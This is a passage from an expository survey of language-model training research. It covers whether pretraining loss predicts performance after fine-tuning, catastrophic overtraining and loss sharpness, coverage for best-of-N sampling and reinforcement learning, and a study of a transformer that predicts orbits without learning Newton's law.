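Larger models provide some evidence that flatter solutions perform better after fine-tuning. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of pretraining because this reduces the loss. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept it constant instead. Their 8-billion-parameter model ended with a loss 0.127 higher than the best model trained the usual way, but scored 1.1 points higher on average after fine-tuning. A 1-billion-parameter model gained 0.3 points. The usual schedules led to solutions two to three times as sharp, and across the smaller models sharpness correlated at −0.71 with the score after fine-tuning. However, only a few models were included in that correlation, and the schedule may have affected more than flatness.

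O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured flatness in models already fine-tuned for business tasks. Among models with the same loss, flatness did not reliably improve predictions of quality. It is a plausible explanation for some of the differences between such models, but developers cannot yet use it to choose one.

### How many tasks improve predictably

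Even when the loss is still falling, individual tasks may not follow it. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study of language models of different sizes. In the best case, the score *y* on a task depends on the validation loss *x* as

$$y=a\,e^{cx}+b$$

With *c* = 1, this is a straight line in perplexity, and a developer can extend it to predict the score of a larger model. Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in such a regular way. The other 28 fell into five groups:

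- Inverse: the score gets worse as the loss falls.
- Nonmonotonic: the score changes direction, for example by rising and then falling.
- Noisy: the score improves, but with so much scatter that the trend is hard to extend.
- Trendless: the score has no visible relation to the loss.
- Breakthrough: the score stays low for a long time and then climbs steeply, so small models give no warning of the rise.

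Among the 28 tasks, the noisy and breakthrough ones do improve as the loss falls, but it is hard to predict by how much. Some of the irregularity comes from how researchers set up the test. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, was nonmonotonic in one study but improved smoothly in another that offered more answer choices and differed in other details. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, appeared to have no trend in the second study because that study's models covered too narrow a range of losses.

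The choice of validation text can even change which training data look better. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on C4, a collection of web pages, with models trained on RedPajama, a more varied collection. On CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, RedPajama models did better at a given loss when the loss was computed on C4, but C4 models did better when it was computed on a collection of computer code. This is probably because RedPajama includes much more code. A C4 model is trained on little code, so by the time it reaches a given loss on code, it may be better at ordinary language than a RedPajama model with the same loss.

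*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. It finds that the logarithm of benchmark accuracy follows a simple power law in the amount of computation when developers keep the ratio of training tokens to parameters fixed. The law predicts accuracy without using the loss, and it applies to models that differ mainly in scale.

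### Choosing between models before fine-tuning

Developers also have to choose between models of the same size, often before fine-tuning them. In *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025) made 50 variants of a 1-billion-parameter model by continuing its pretraining on 100 billion tokens each time, with different objectives, data mixtures or filtering. They then fine-tuned every variant and checked, for each of the 1,225 possible pairs, whether the one with the lower perplexity performed better.

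Usually it had not. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each guide ranked wrongly, so guessing would score 50:

| Guide | Commonsense reasoning | Answering from retrieved documents | Answering from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 66.8 | 62.0 | 64.6 |
| Perplexity on hidden spans | 29.7 | 37.8 | 39.1 |
| Score from five examples, no fine-tuning | 30.4 | 23.4 | 29.6 |
| Trained combination of guides | 24.7 | 27.3 | 24.7 |

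The second guide measures how well the model fills in short stretches of hidden text. The third measures how well it answers questions from retrieved documents after seeing five solved examples. The last is a classifier that Zeng and colleagues trained on pairs from 60% of the variants and tested on the rest. On those test pairs, the third guide had error rates of 31.3%, 27.6% and 31.7%, so the classifier's advantage was clear on two tasks and negligible on the other.

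An error rate well above 50% means that the variant with lower perplexity usually performs worse after fine-tuning. The variants' different pretraining objectives probably explain much of this. A model trained to fill in hidden spans is trained less on predicting the next token, which is what ordinary perplexity measures, but span filling often improves performance after fine-tuning. The result is strong evidence against using next-token perplexity to compare models with different objectives, but much weaker evidence against using it to compare models that all learned by predicting the next token on the same data.

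*Evaluating Federated Pre-Training* (Großer, Heuer and colleagues, 2026) used the same data and objective to compare 26 small models trained by federated learning, in which many participants train one model without sharing their data, and one model trained centrally. Perplexity on held-out pretraining text ranked the models almost exactly as perplexity on the text of GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tasks, did (rank correlation 0.93). Lower perplexity should go with higher GLUE scores, so a good predictor would have a correlation close to −1 with those scores. After the models were fine-tuned on the GLUE tasks, the correlation between their pretraining perplexity and their scores was only −0.25. When only new heads were trained, it was 0.38, meaning that models with worse perplexity tended to score slightly better.

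The first correlation is unsurprising, because it compares next-token prediction on two kinds of text. The second is hard to interpret, because pretraining had hardly helped these models. They had only 16 million parameters and scored between 50.0 and 53.1 after full fine-tuning, while models that started from random weights scored between 50.9 and 52.6. If fine-tuning works as well without pretraining, its results are no guide to which pretraining was better. The experiment is a useful criticism of GLUE as a test for very small models, but it provides little evidence about models that benefit from pretraining.

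### One curve for each set of training data

The best evidence in favour of the loss comes from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*. They collected over 6,000 checkpoints and plotted each model's loss on general text against its loss on benchmark questions. For a given set of pretraining data, the points lay close to a single curve:

$$L_{\text{test}}\approx K\,(L_{\text{val}}-E_{\text{val}})^{\kappa}+E_{\text{test}}$$

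Here *E*<sub>val</sub> and *E*<sub>test</sub> are the lowest losses that training on those data can reach, and *K* and κ set the shape of the curve. If *E*<sub>val</sub> is 2.0, *E*<sub>test</sub> is 1.5, *K* is 0.8 and κ is 1, any model with a validation loss of 2.5 should have a test loss of 1.9, however its developers reached that validation loss.

Changing the pretraining data moved the curve substantially. The tokenizer had a small effect, and model size, context length and optimizer settings had almost none. Even replacing a transformer with Mamba hardly moved the curve.

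Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this the perplexity–capability correspondence and use it to compare architectures using little computation. If loss determines capability for fixed data, the architecture that reaches a given loss with less computation is better. They tested the correspondence on models with up to 134 million parameters, using two transformer designs that differ in where they normalise activations. On several easy benchmarks, both designs followed the same trend between loss and performance. They warn that the correspondence fails when the data change, so the method cannot be used to choose training data.

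But Mayilvahanan and colleagues measure "capability" by the loss on the correct answer, which can fall without any change in accuracy. If a model raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.05 while a wrong answer stays at 0.10, the loss falls by 1.6 but the model still chooses the wrong answer. In their experiments, Mamba never did better than guessing on the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions, yet its loss there followed the curve as well as any other. A task can therefore fit this law closely and still be trendless or a breakthrough task in accuracy.

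Models with nearly the same pretraining loss can also differ in downstream performance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, trained two models with 3 billion parameters on the same data, reaching pretraining losses of 1.606 and 1.602. Without fine-tuning, the first solved 44% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and the second solved 59%. The first averaged 37.1% accuracy on eight benchmarks and the second 40.3%, although the second did worse on one of them, a test of graduate-level science.

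The models differed only in how training combined the gradients from successive batches. The usual method adds them up and then updates the weights. Nexus takes a small step after each batch on a copy of the model, and uses the copy's total movement as the update. This favours weights for which different sources of text, such as code and encyclopedia articles, call for similar changes. Chen and colleagues argue that the best weights for each source then lie closer together, and that weights close to the best for every known source are also likely to be close to the best for a new task. In a simplified model where every task's loss has the same bowl shape, the expected loss on a new task is

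$$L_{\text{new}}=L_{\text{train}}+\frac{a}{K}\,\sigma^2$$

where *K* is now the number of sources, σ<sup>2</sup> is how widely their best weights spread, and *a* is the steepness of the bowl. Flatness lowers *a*, while Nexus aims to lower σ<sup>2</sup>.

The two results are compatible. The second model's loss on GSM8K was only 0.032 lower than the first's, 1.227 against 1.259. On a plot of thousands of checkpoints, the two models would appear to lie on the same curve. But if the loss is an average per token, as is usual, a difference of 0.032 makes a 100-token solution about 25 times as probable. A maths problem needs many correct steps in a row, so small differences in loss can have a large effect on accuracy. The correspondence can hold well enough to compare architectures over a wide range of losses and still fail to predict a 15-point gain.

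### Adaptation and the choice of recipe

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested only pretrained models that had not been fine-tuned. The result of fine-tuning also depends on how well the weights respond to further training, which pretraining loss does not measure. For example, using a constant learning rate during pretraining made the loss worse but the fine-tuned model better, on the same data.

Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, pretrained five groups of models, varying the amount of weight decay within each group, and fine-tuned them on reasoning tasks. In four groups, the weight decay that gave the best results after fine-tuning was higher than the one that gave the lowest pretraining loss, and in the fifth they were the same. For the group trained on the most text, the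 usual setting of 0.1 gave a lower loss than 0.3, but 0.3 gave better results after fine-tuning.

Pretraining loss can still predict performance well after further training. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pretrained models on records of human chess games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning and then used reinforcement learning to reward them for solving chess puzzles. For a given amount of reinforcement learning, the pretraining loss predicted well how many puzzles a model would solve. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text followed a similar pattern. Checkpoints with more pretraining improved faster during reinforcement learning and performed better after it.

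The chess models differed in size and in how much they had trained, while the recipe stayed the same. Their losses therefore covered a wide range, and a lower loss meant a generally stronger model. Yano and colleagues and Han and colleagues changed the recipe itself, in ways that affected the loss modestly and the response to fine-tuning as well. A developer who wants to know whether a larger run of the same recipe is going well can learn a lot from the loss. One who has to choose between two recipes with similar losses should fine-tune both and compare the results. (Even within one recipe, very long pretraining can make a model harder to fine-tune.)

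Fine-tuning loss has similar limits. O'Neill and colleagues found that it ranked fine-tuned models by quality reasonably well when the starting model, data and recipe were the same (correlations between −0.38 and −0.88), but not across model families.

Comparisons of finished models from different developers don't control for differences in how the models were built. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families on six hard benchmarks. Loss on general web text had a rank correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark results. The study then had each model read solutions written by stronger models and computed 80 statistics, such as how often the model's top choice matched the next token. A ranking rule based on these statistics, fitted to the results on four benchmarks, reached an average correlation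 of 0.81 when tested on the other two.

More relevant text alone was not enough to achieve this, since an earlier method that also measures loss on expert solutions reached only 0.33. Patel and colleagues' procedure most often chose a statistic that counts correct predictions and gives more weight to rare tokens, which reduces the influence of the many easy tokens that dominate an ordinary average. The best statistic on its own reached 0.54. The full rule needs benchmark results from other models and tasks before it can rank anything, so only developers who already have some idea of what they want the model to do can use it.

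## Longer pretraining can make language models harder to fine-tune

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that pretraining a language model on far more text than is efficient for its size can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. They call this effect catastrophic overtraining. Developers train small models this way because small models take less compute to run, and because a falling pretraining loss within a single run normally means that the model is improving. A common rule from 2022 recommends about 20 tokens per parameter, but Llama-3-8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens, nearly 1,900 per parameter.

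### Two checkpoints of OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B is an open model with about a billion parameters, and its developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Springer and colleagues fine-tuned a series of these checkpoints on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations for teaching a model to follow instructions. For each checkpoint, they picked the learning rate that worked best on the new task and averaged the results of three runs.

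Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints improved steadily with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower than the one trained on 2.3 trillion on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2% lower on the science questions of ARC. Overall, it performed no better than a checkpoint trained on half as many tokens, 1.5 trillion.

When the researchers instead taught the checkpoints to answer questions about images, scores on the image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, but scores declined on other tests, such as PIQA, which covers everyday physical reasoning. This kind of loss is called forgetting, because fine-tuning on one task damages abilities the model already had.

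The losses are small, and Springer and colleagues did not find the effect in 7-billion-parameter OLMo models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be immune, or these may not have trained for long enough, since 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for a 7B model, compared with 3,000 for OLMo-1B. All the OLMo-1B checkpoints also came from one run in which the learning rate fell over time, so the later checkpoints had trained at lower learning rates as well as on more text.

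To remove that difference, the team trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. They then fine-tuned the models on several tasks and measured perplexity on the new task and on web text. Even with the best learning rate in each case, long pretraining of the 30-million-parameter model eventually worsened web-text perplexity after fine-tuning on four of six tasks. It also worsened perplexity on the new task for two of the six.

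This seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, whose models did better on downstream tasks when pretraining continued after the loss had levelled off. Springer and colleagues reply that pretraining on web text rarely reaches that point.

### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning changes the weights in a way that depends on the task. To see whether any change would do, Springer and colleagues added random noise instead:

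$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\epsilon,\qquad \epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\gamma^2\Sigma)$$

Here θ stands for the pretrained weights, Σ for the spread of the weights before training, and γ for the strength of the noise. At any given strength, the noise raised perplexity more in models with more pretraining. The researchers call this progressive sensitivity.

A small increase in sensitivity is enough to cancel out the benefit of more pretraining. Suppose two successive extensions of pretraining lower a model's perplexity from 30 to 28 and then to 27, while the increase in perplexity from a fixed amount of noise grows from 1 to 2 and then to 4. Perplexity after the noise is 31, then 30, then 31, so the second extension improves the original model but makes the altered one worse. With stronger noise, this reversal happens earlier in pretraining.

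Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. A lower learning rate does less damage because it changes the weights less, but the model may not fully learn the new task. Whether tuning the learning rate prevents the harm depends on how the best rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the model can keep improving on both old and new tasks. If it falls slowly, old abilities suffer, and if it does not fall at all, the new task can suffer too.

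Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, connect sensitivity to the flatness discussed in the previous section. After long pretraining the loss has almost no slope left, so a change Δ in the weights raises it by approximately

$$L(\theta+\Delta)-L(\theta)\approx\tfrac12\,\|\Delta\|^2\,\kappa$$

where κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in the direction of the change. If the curvature doubles, the same fine-tuning step does twice the damage, and the step would have to shrink to 71% of its length to do no more damage than before. In 60-million-parameter models, Watts and colleagues found that this curvature rose with the number of pretraining tokens. The formula usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining, so it is a rough guide.

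### When the theory makes harm inevitable

Springer and colleagues also analyse a two-layer linear network, where they can calculate the turning point. Pretraining consists of learning a set of features with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … , and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. Each new feature lowers the pretraining loss by the square of its strength. It also gives the noise another place to do damage. For a network with inputs of dimension *d*, learning feature *n* changes the expected loss after noise by at least

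$$(2d\gamma^2-\sigma_n)\,\sigma_n$$

If the two layers share each feature's strength equally, the bound is exact. Taking that case, with 2*d*γ² = 1:

| Feature | Strength | Loss removed by learning it | Extra damage from noise | Change in loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 9 | 3 | −6 |
| Second | 2 | 4 | 2 | −2 |
| Third | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.25 |

The third feature improves the pretrained network but makes the noisy network worse. All later features are even weaker, so pretraining past this point only increases the loss after noise.

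The fine-tuning task uses the same features as pretraining, but at different strengths. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in pretraining and 3 in the new task. If the network has learned the feature, fine-tuning moves it from 1 to 3, which leaves a squared error of 4 on the pretraining task. If the network never learned it, the feature stays at zero during fine-tuning and the error is 1. The network that trained long enough to learn the feature therefore ends up worse at the pretraining task. Springer and colleagues prove that this is inevitable for unrestricted fine-tuning if, from some point on, the remaining features are all sufficiently stronger in the new task than in pretraining. A penalty on moving away from the pretrained weights can postpone the harm, but it worsens the fit to the new task.

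"Inevitable" is a strong word for what the proof establishes about language models. The proof assumes that fine-tuning cannot create a feature that pretraining missed, which is true of this linear network but hardly true of a transformer. It also covers only the loss on the original task. In the example, the network with less pretraining forgets less but cannot learn the new task's feature, whereas with longer pretraining OLMo-1B also got worse at following instructions.

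### More tokens or a lower learning rate

Later work has also found that models become more fragile with longer pretraining, but disputes the cause. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) tested how much a small disturbance early in fine-tuning changes the solution a run reaches. Longer pretraining made small vision models more stable, but could make OLMo less stable when fine-tuned on school maths problems.

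In *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026) found that later checkpoints of several models forgot more when fine-tuned at high learning rates. They attribute this to lowering the learning rate during pretraining. A high learning rate tends to keep a network out of sharply curved regions of the loss landscape, where large steps would be unstable, and lowering the rate lets the network settle into them.

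Their best evidence comes from models whose learning rate stayed constant until it dropped in a final phase of training. In two such models, SmolLM3-3B and Apertus-8B, sensitivity to noise stayed flat while the rate was constant, even as the number of tokens grew, then rose steeply when the rate fell. Forgetting in SmolLM3-3B jumped at the same point. If the number of tokens alone were responsible, both should have risen throughout training.

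However, a difference in final learning rate cannot explain the results of Springer and colleagues' controlled runs, because all of them ended with a learning rate of zero. The two accounts may still be compatible, since a longer run on a gradually falling schedule also includes more updates at low learning rates. Rofin and colleagues describe their evidence linking learning rate to sharpness as partly correlational, and most of their experiments used models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

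They also recommend the lowest fine-tuning learning rate that still gives good results on the new task. Among runs that reached the same training loss on the fine-tuning data, those with lower rates kept more of the model's general abilities. Higher rates changed the model's internal features more for each unit of improvement in the loss.

### Accepting a worse pretraining loss

If sharpness causes the damage, developers can train for flatness. Watts and colleagues used sharpness-aware minimization, or SAM, which minimises the highest loss within a small distance ρ of the current weights:

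$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\|\epsilon\|\le\rho} L(\theta+\epsilon)$$

Each update in sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) first moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and then applies that gradient to the original weights. For a 60-million-parameter model, fine-tuning on computer code raised the loss on web text by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM and by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining. The pretraining loss was similar or slightly worse with SAM. Models pretrained with SAM also forgot less than ordinary models with the same pretraining loss, which suggests that SAM does more than slow training down, which would have an effect like stopping early.

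SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for each update, so the team also tried using it only at the end of pretraining. They took an OLMo-2-1B model already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it on another 50 billion, with or without SAM. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored slightly lower on a set of benchmarks, averaging 42.9 against 43.2. But its performance fell 31% less after fine-tuning on one set of maths problems, 22% less on another and 35% less on general instructions. Compressing the weights to 4 bits, which also disturbs them, reduced its performance 40% less. SAM did not reduce forgetting after fine-tuning on texts about music, and Watts and colleagues do not explain why.

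Changing the learning rate takes less compute. In their small models, decaying the rate over the last 20% of training gave the best pretraining loss, but decaying it over the last 5%, the shortest period they tried, gave the best trade-off between learning and forgetting. Yano and colleagues also tested the constant learning rate described in the previous section in a longer run. After 2 trillion tokens, their 1-billion-parameter model with a constant rate had a loss 0.048 higher than the best model with a falling rate, but scored 0.7 points higher after fine-tuning.

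Higher weight decay is a less certain remedy, because Han and colleagues measured how well a model learns a new task, not how much it forgets. The best setting for OLMo-2-1B, judged after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks, also fell from 1.0 with 20 pretraining tokens per parameter to 0.3 with 140. Higher weight decay may help by making information easier to extract, which leaves less for fine-tuning to do. Linear probes predicted the sentiment and topic of a text more accurately from models trained with it. Han and colleagues caution that for very large or heavily overtrained models, a much lower pretraining loss may matter more than adaptability.

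Even when the pretrained model is fixed, changing the fine-tuning can reduce the harm from long pretraining. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) repeated the OLMo-1B experiment with a gradual transition from the pretraining loss to the instruction-tuning loss. This reduced the harm, as did mixing some pretraining text into the data throughout fine-tuning. The harm therefore depends on how training moves from one objective to the other as well as on the pretrained weights.

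### What repeated sampling needs

Flatness describes how well a model withstands later changes to its weights. Other work examines what the model must already be able to do. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) considers best-of-N sampling, in which a model produces *N* answers to a question and a checker picks the best. The model only needs to give good answers often enough for one to appear among the *N*.

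This property is called coverage, the probability that a model puts on good answers. If a model gives the right answer with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* samples is right is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Two hypothetical models answer questions that each have one right answer. Model A gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 on 80% of the questions and 0.00001 on the rest. Model B gives it a probability of 0.05 on every question. A's cross-entropy is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 11.51 = 2.31, and B's is −log 0.05 = 3.00.

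| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (lower is better) | 2.31 | 3.00 |
| Questions solved with 1 sample | 79.2% | 5.0% |
| Questions solved with 32 samples | 80.0% | 80.6% |
| Questions solved with 100 samples | 80.0% | 99.4% |

A is better for a user who wants a single answer. With 100 samples and a reliable checker, B is much better, because A almost never produces the right answer to the remaining fifth of the questions.

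Chen and colleagues measure coverage by how much of it is missing. Let π be the distribution of good answers and π̂ the model. Draw a question *x* and a good answer *y* from π, and count the answer as missed if the model gives it at most 1/*N* of its probability under π:

$$\text{Cov}_N(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)=\Pr_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\hat\pi(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

A lower coverage profile is better, despite the name. In the example, π gives the right answer probability 1. At *N* = 100, A misses 20% of the answers and B misses none, since 1/0.05 = 20, which is less than 100. At *N* = 10, A still misses 20%, but B misses all of them. The better model therefore depends on how many samples the user can draw.

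Good coverage is sufficient for best-of-N because an answer that the model underweights by less than a factor of *N* will probably appear within a small multiple of *N* samples. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) states that if the model misses at most half of the answers at level *N*, then 2*N* log(1/ε) samples bring its success rate to within Cov<sub>N</sub> + ε of that of π. For B, with *N* = 21 and ε = 0.01, this gives 194 samples to solve 99% of the questions, although the true number is 90.

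Coverage is also necessary in the worst case. If the only acceptable answer has a probability far below 1/*N*, *N* samples will almost certainly not include it, however good the checker is.

### Why next-token training improves coverage anyway

A low enough cross-entropy does guarantee coverage, but the guarantee is weak. Chen and colleagues show that the missed share is at most

$$\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\hat\pi)}{\log(N/e)}$$

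where the numerator is the model's cross-entropy minus the lowest possible cross-entropy, which is zero in the example. At *N* = 100, the bound is 64% for A and 83% for B. The true figures are 20% and 0%, so the bound even ranks the models the wrong way round.

The bound is weaker for long answers, because the excess loss adds up over tokens. At 0.01 per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens has an excess loss of 10, and the bound gives no guarantee until *N* is above about 60,000. The bound was much too pessimistic when Chen and colleagues trained transformers to find paths through graphs. The excess loss grew in proportion to path length, but the missed share did not depend on length.

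Cross-entropy and coverage can give very different results when an answer is rare. Suppose the correct distribution gives some answer a probability of 0.001, and a model learns from 500 examples by copying the frequencies it sees. There is a 61% chance that the answer never appears in those examples, in which case the model gives it a probability of zero and the expected cross-entropy is infinite. Yet the missed answer accounts for only 0.001 of the correct distribution. Cross-entropy depends on how far the model underestimates an answer's probability, while coverage at level *N* counts only whether it does so by a factor of *N* or more.

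For the same reason, coverage can improve faster than cross-entropy as the training data grow. If a model misses a training answer, meaning that it underweights the answer by a factor of at least *N* compared with the true distribution, this adds at least log *N* to its loss. At *N* = 100, that is 4.6 per answer. A model that missed many answers could offset this only by giving the others more probability than the true distribution does, and this gain is limited because probabilities add up to 1. The model that fits the training data best therefore cannot miss many of the answers. Chen and colleagues turn this argument into a bound on the share of answers missed in new data. Part of the bound shrinks as *N* grows, and it avoids the direct dependence on answer length that makes the cross-entropy guarantee so weak.

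This partly justifies the proxy, because minimising the next-token loss pushes the network to keep good answers likely enough to be found by repeated sampling, even though the objective doesn't explicitly require it. Model A does not contradict this, because it is far from the minimum. The questions it misses account for 2.30 of its loss of 2.31, so almost any further reduction has to come from giving their answers more probability. The loss is a poor guide for choosing between A and B, but reducing it further would correct A's main fault.

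The theorem behind this defence assumes that some model of the chosen type matches the data distribution exactly, and that good answers are reasonably common in the data. It also describes the model that best fits the training data, which real training may not find. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a simplified language model, plain stochastic gradient descent can have poor coverage on long sequences, and that rescaling the gradients removes the dependence on length. In their graph experiments, coverage sometimes got worse late in training while the cross-entropy was still improving.

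They propose choosing a checkpoint by tournament instead of by lowest loss. For each pair of checkpoints, the tournament counts the held-out answers to which one gives at least *N* times as much probability as the other. Each checkpoint's score is the highest count any other checkpoint gets against it, and the lowest score wins. At *N* = 100, B wins because it gives 5,000 times as much probability as A to the answers A misses, while A never exceeds B by more than a factor of 20. At *N* = 10, A wins. The procedure doesn't require knowing the true distribution, and in the graph experiments it picked better checkpoints for repeated sampling than choosing by lowest loss did.

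### From repeated sampling to reinforcement learning

Developers usually want a model that gives the right answer the first time, and they often train for this with reinforcement learning. The model tries a problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, that problem provides no signal. With 16 attempts per question, model B would find at least one right answer to 56% of the questions at the start of training, and could in principle learn from any of them. Model A would practically never get a signal from the fifth of the questions that it misses, unless learning on the other questions helped.

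The theorems do not cover reinforcement learning, and *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) points out that the consequences of the coverage profile are less clear there than for best-of-N. The experimental results are still consistent with the theorems. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), training with a simple success-or-failure reward failed completely for versions of Qwen3-8B that had almost no chance of producing the target quotation beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes how models improved by reinforcement learning do better than the original models when given few samples, but the original models often catch up when given many. Much of the effect of reinforcement learning therefore seems to be that models succeed more often at tasks they could already sometimes do.

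Malladi and colleagues used coverage to redesign the supervised fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of answers the model can already produce, which can take probability away from other useful answers. Their method, TailSFT, skips the examples whose loss has fallen most since fine-tuning began. On MBPP+, a set of programming problems, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model trained with TailSFT solved slightly fewer problems on the first attempt than one trained with ordinary fine-tuning (51.4% against 53.0%), but more within 16 attempts (78.8% against 74.7%). TailSFT brought no gain on OMEGA, a set of maths problems. Where coverage improved, reinforcement learning from the TailSFT checkpoints raised first-attempt accuracy by up to 3.9 points more than the same training from ordinary checkpoints.

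## A transformer that predicts orbits without learning gravity

A network can predict a sequence because it has learned the process that produced it, or because it has found another method that gives the same predictions. It is hard to tell which with ordinary text, because nobody can write down the process behind it. Orbits are a better test case because Newton's law of gravitation describes them. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang et al., 2025) trained a transformer that predicted planetary positions almost perfectly, but concluded from further tests that it had not learned anything like Newton's law. Two later papers dispute what this failure means.

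### Ten million solar systems

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets. They ignored the planets' pull on each other, which is tiny compared with the star's. Each training sequence listed the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals of either a week or six months. They divided each axis into 7,000 bins to turn positions into tokens, then trained a 109-million-parameter transformer with the usual next-token loss.

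In new solar systems, the model's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the planets' positions. Even when it predicted 100 steps ahead, its squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that a planet stays where it is.

Newton's law gives the force between a planet of mass *m*<sub>1</sub> and a star of mass *m*<sub>2</sub> at distance *r*:

$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

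The team first fine-tuned the transformer to predict the direction and relative size of this force for the eight planets of our solar system, using labels for 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. A very simple method, which looks up the two most similar labelled points, did well when given the true masses, positions and velocities, so the labels were sufficient for a method with that information.

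Next, they fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in about 10,000 simulated systems with one planet each. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so positions alone do not reveal how strong the force is. To get round this, the training data included two force values from each test system, which left distance as the only thing that changed within a system. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits given data, to five random samples of the model's predictions:

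| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*<sub>1</sub>*m*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sup>2</sup> |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/*r* + *m*<sub>2</sub>) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 *m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*<sub>1</sub>)) |
| 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*<sub>1</sub>) |
| 5 | cos(cos(*e*<sup>*m*<sub>2</sub></sup>)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance. When the researchers applied the same search to the look-up method's predictions, it found Newton's law all five times.

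The results show that the transformer's predictions followed no simple law, and certainly not Newton's. Vafa and colleagues go further and say the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. They may be reading too much into the formulas, because one fine-tuned model made all the predictions, and symbolic regression returns its best short formula even when the data are irregular.

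### The inductive bias probe

Force is only one quantity that depends on the physical state of a system. Vafa and colleagues also wanted to know whether the model uses that state when it learns new tasks in general. A few labelled examples are compatible with many rules, so the way a model extrapolates from them shows which rules it prefers, its inductive bias. Their inductive bias probe has five steps:

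1. Choose the state to test for. For orbits, it consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create many small datasets whose labels depend only on the state. For orbits there were 100, each with 100 examples labelled by a different weighted sum of the state's numbers.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the pretrained model on each dataset.
4. Collect every copy's predictions for the same new inputs.
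5. Compare the predictions for pairs of inputs.

If two inputs have the same state, every copy should give them the same answer, because the labels depend only on the state. If their states differ, at least some copies should give them different answers. The probe does not require any copy to learn the right rule, since 100 examples may not be enough to determine it.

When the number of states is finite and the answers are yes or no, two scores capture this. Write φ(*x*) for the state of input *x*, and *m*<sub>D</sub>(*x*) for the answer after fine-tuning on dataset *D*:

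$$\text{respect}=\Pr\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)=\phi(x')\big]$$

$$\text{distinguish}=1-\Pr\big[m_D(x)=m_D(x')\mid\phi(x)\neq\phi(x')\big]$$

A model that always answers "yes" gets a perfect score on the first measure but zero on the second, so both are needed. For orbits, where states vary continuously, the researchers compared the distances between the transformer's predictions with the distances between the predictions of a model that had the true state. The two sets of distances matched poorly. The transformer often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones. Pretraining on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, where each visibly moves the other, gave nearly the same result.

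### A walk on a line and a board game

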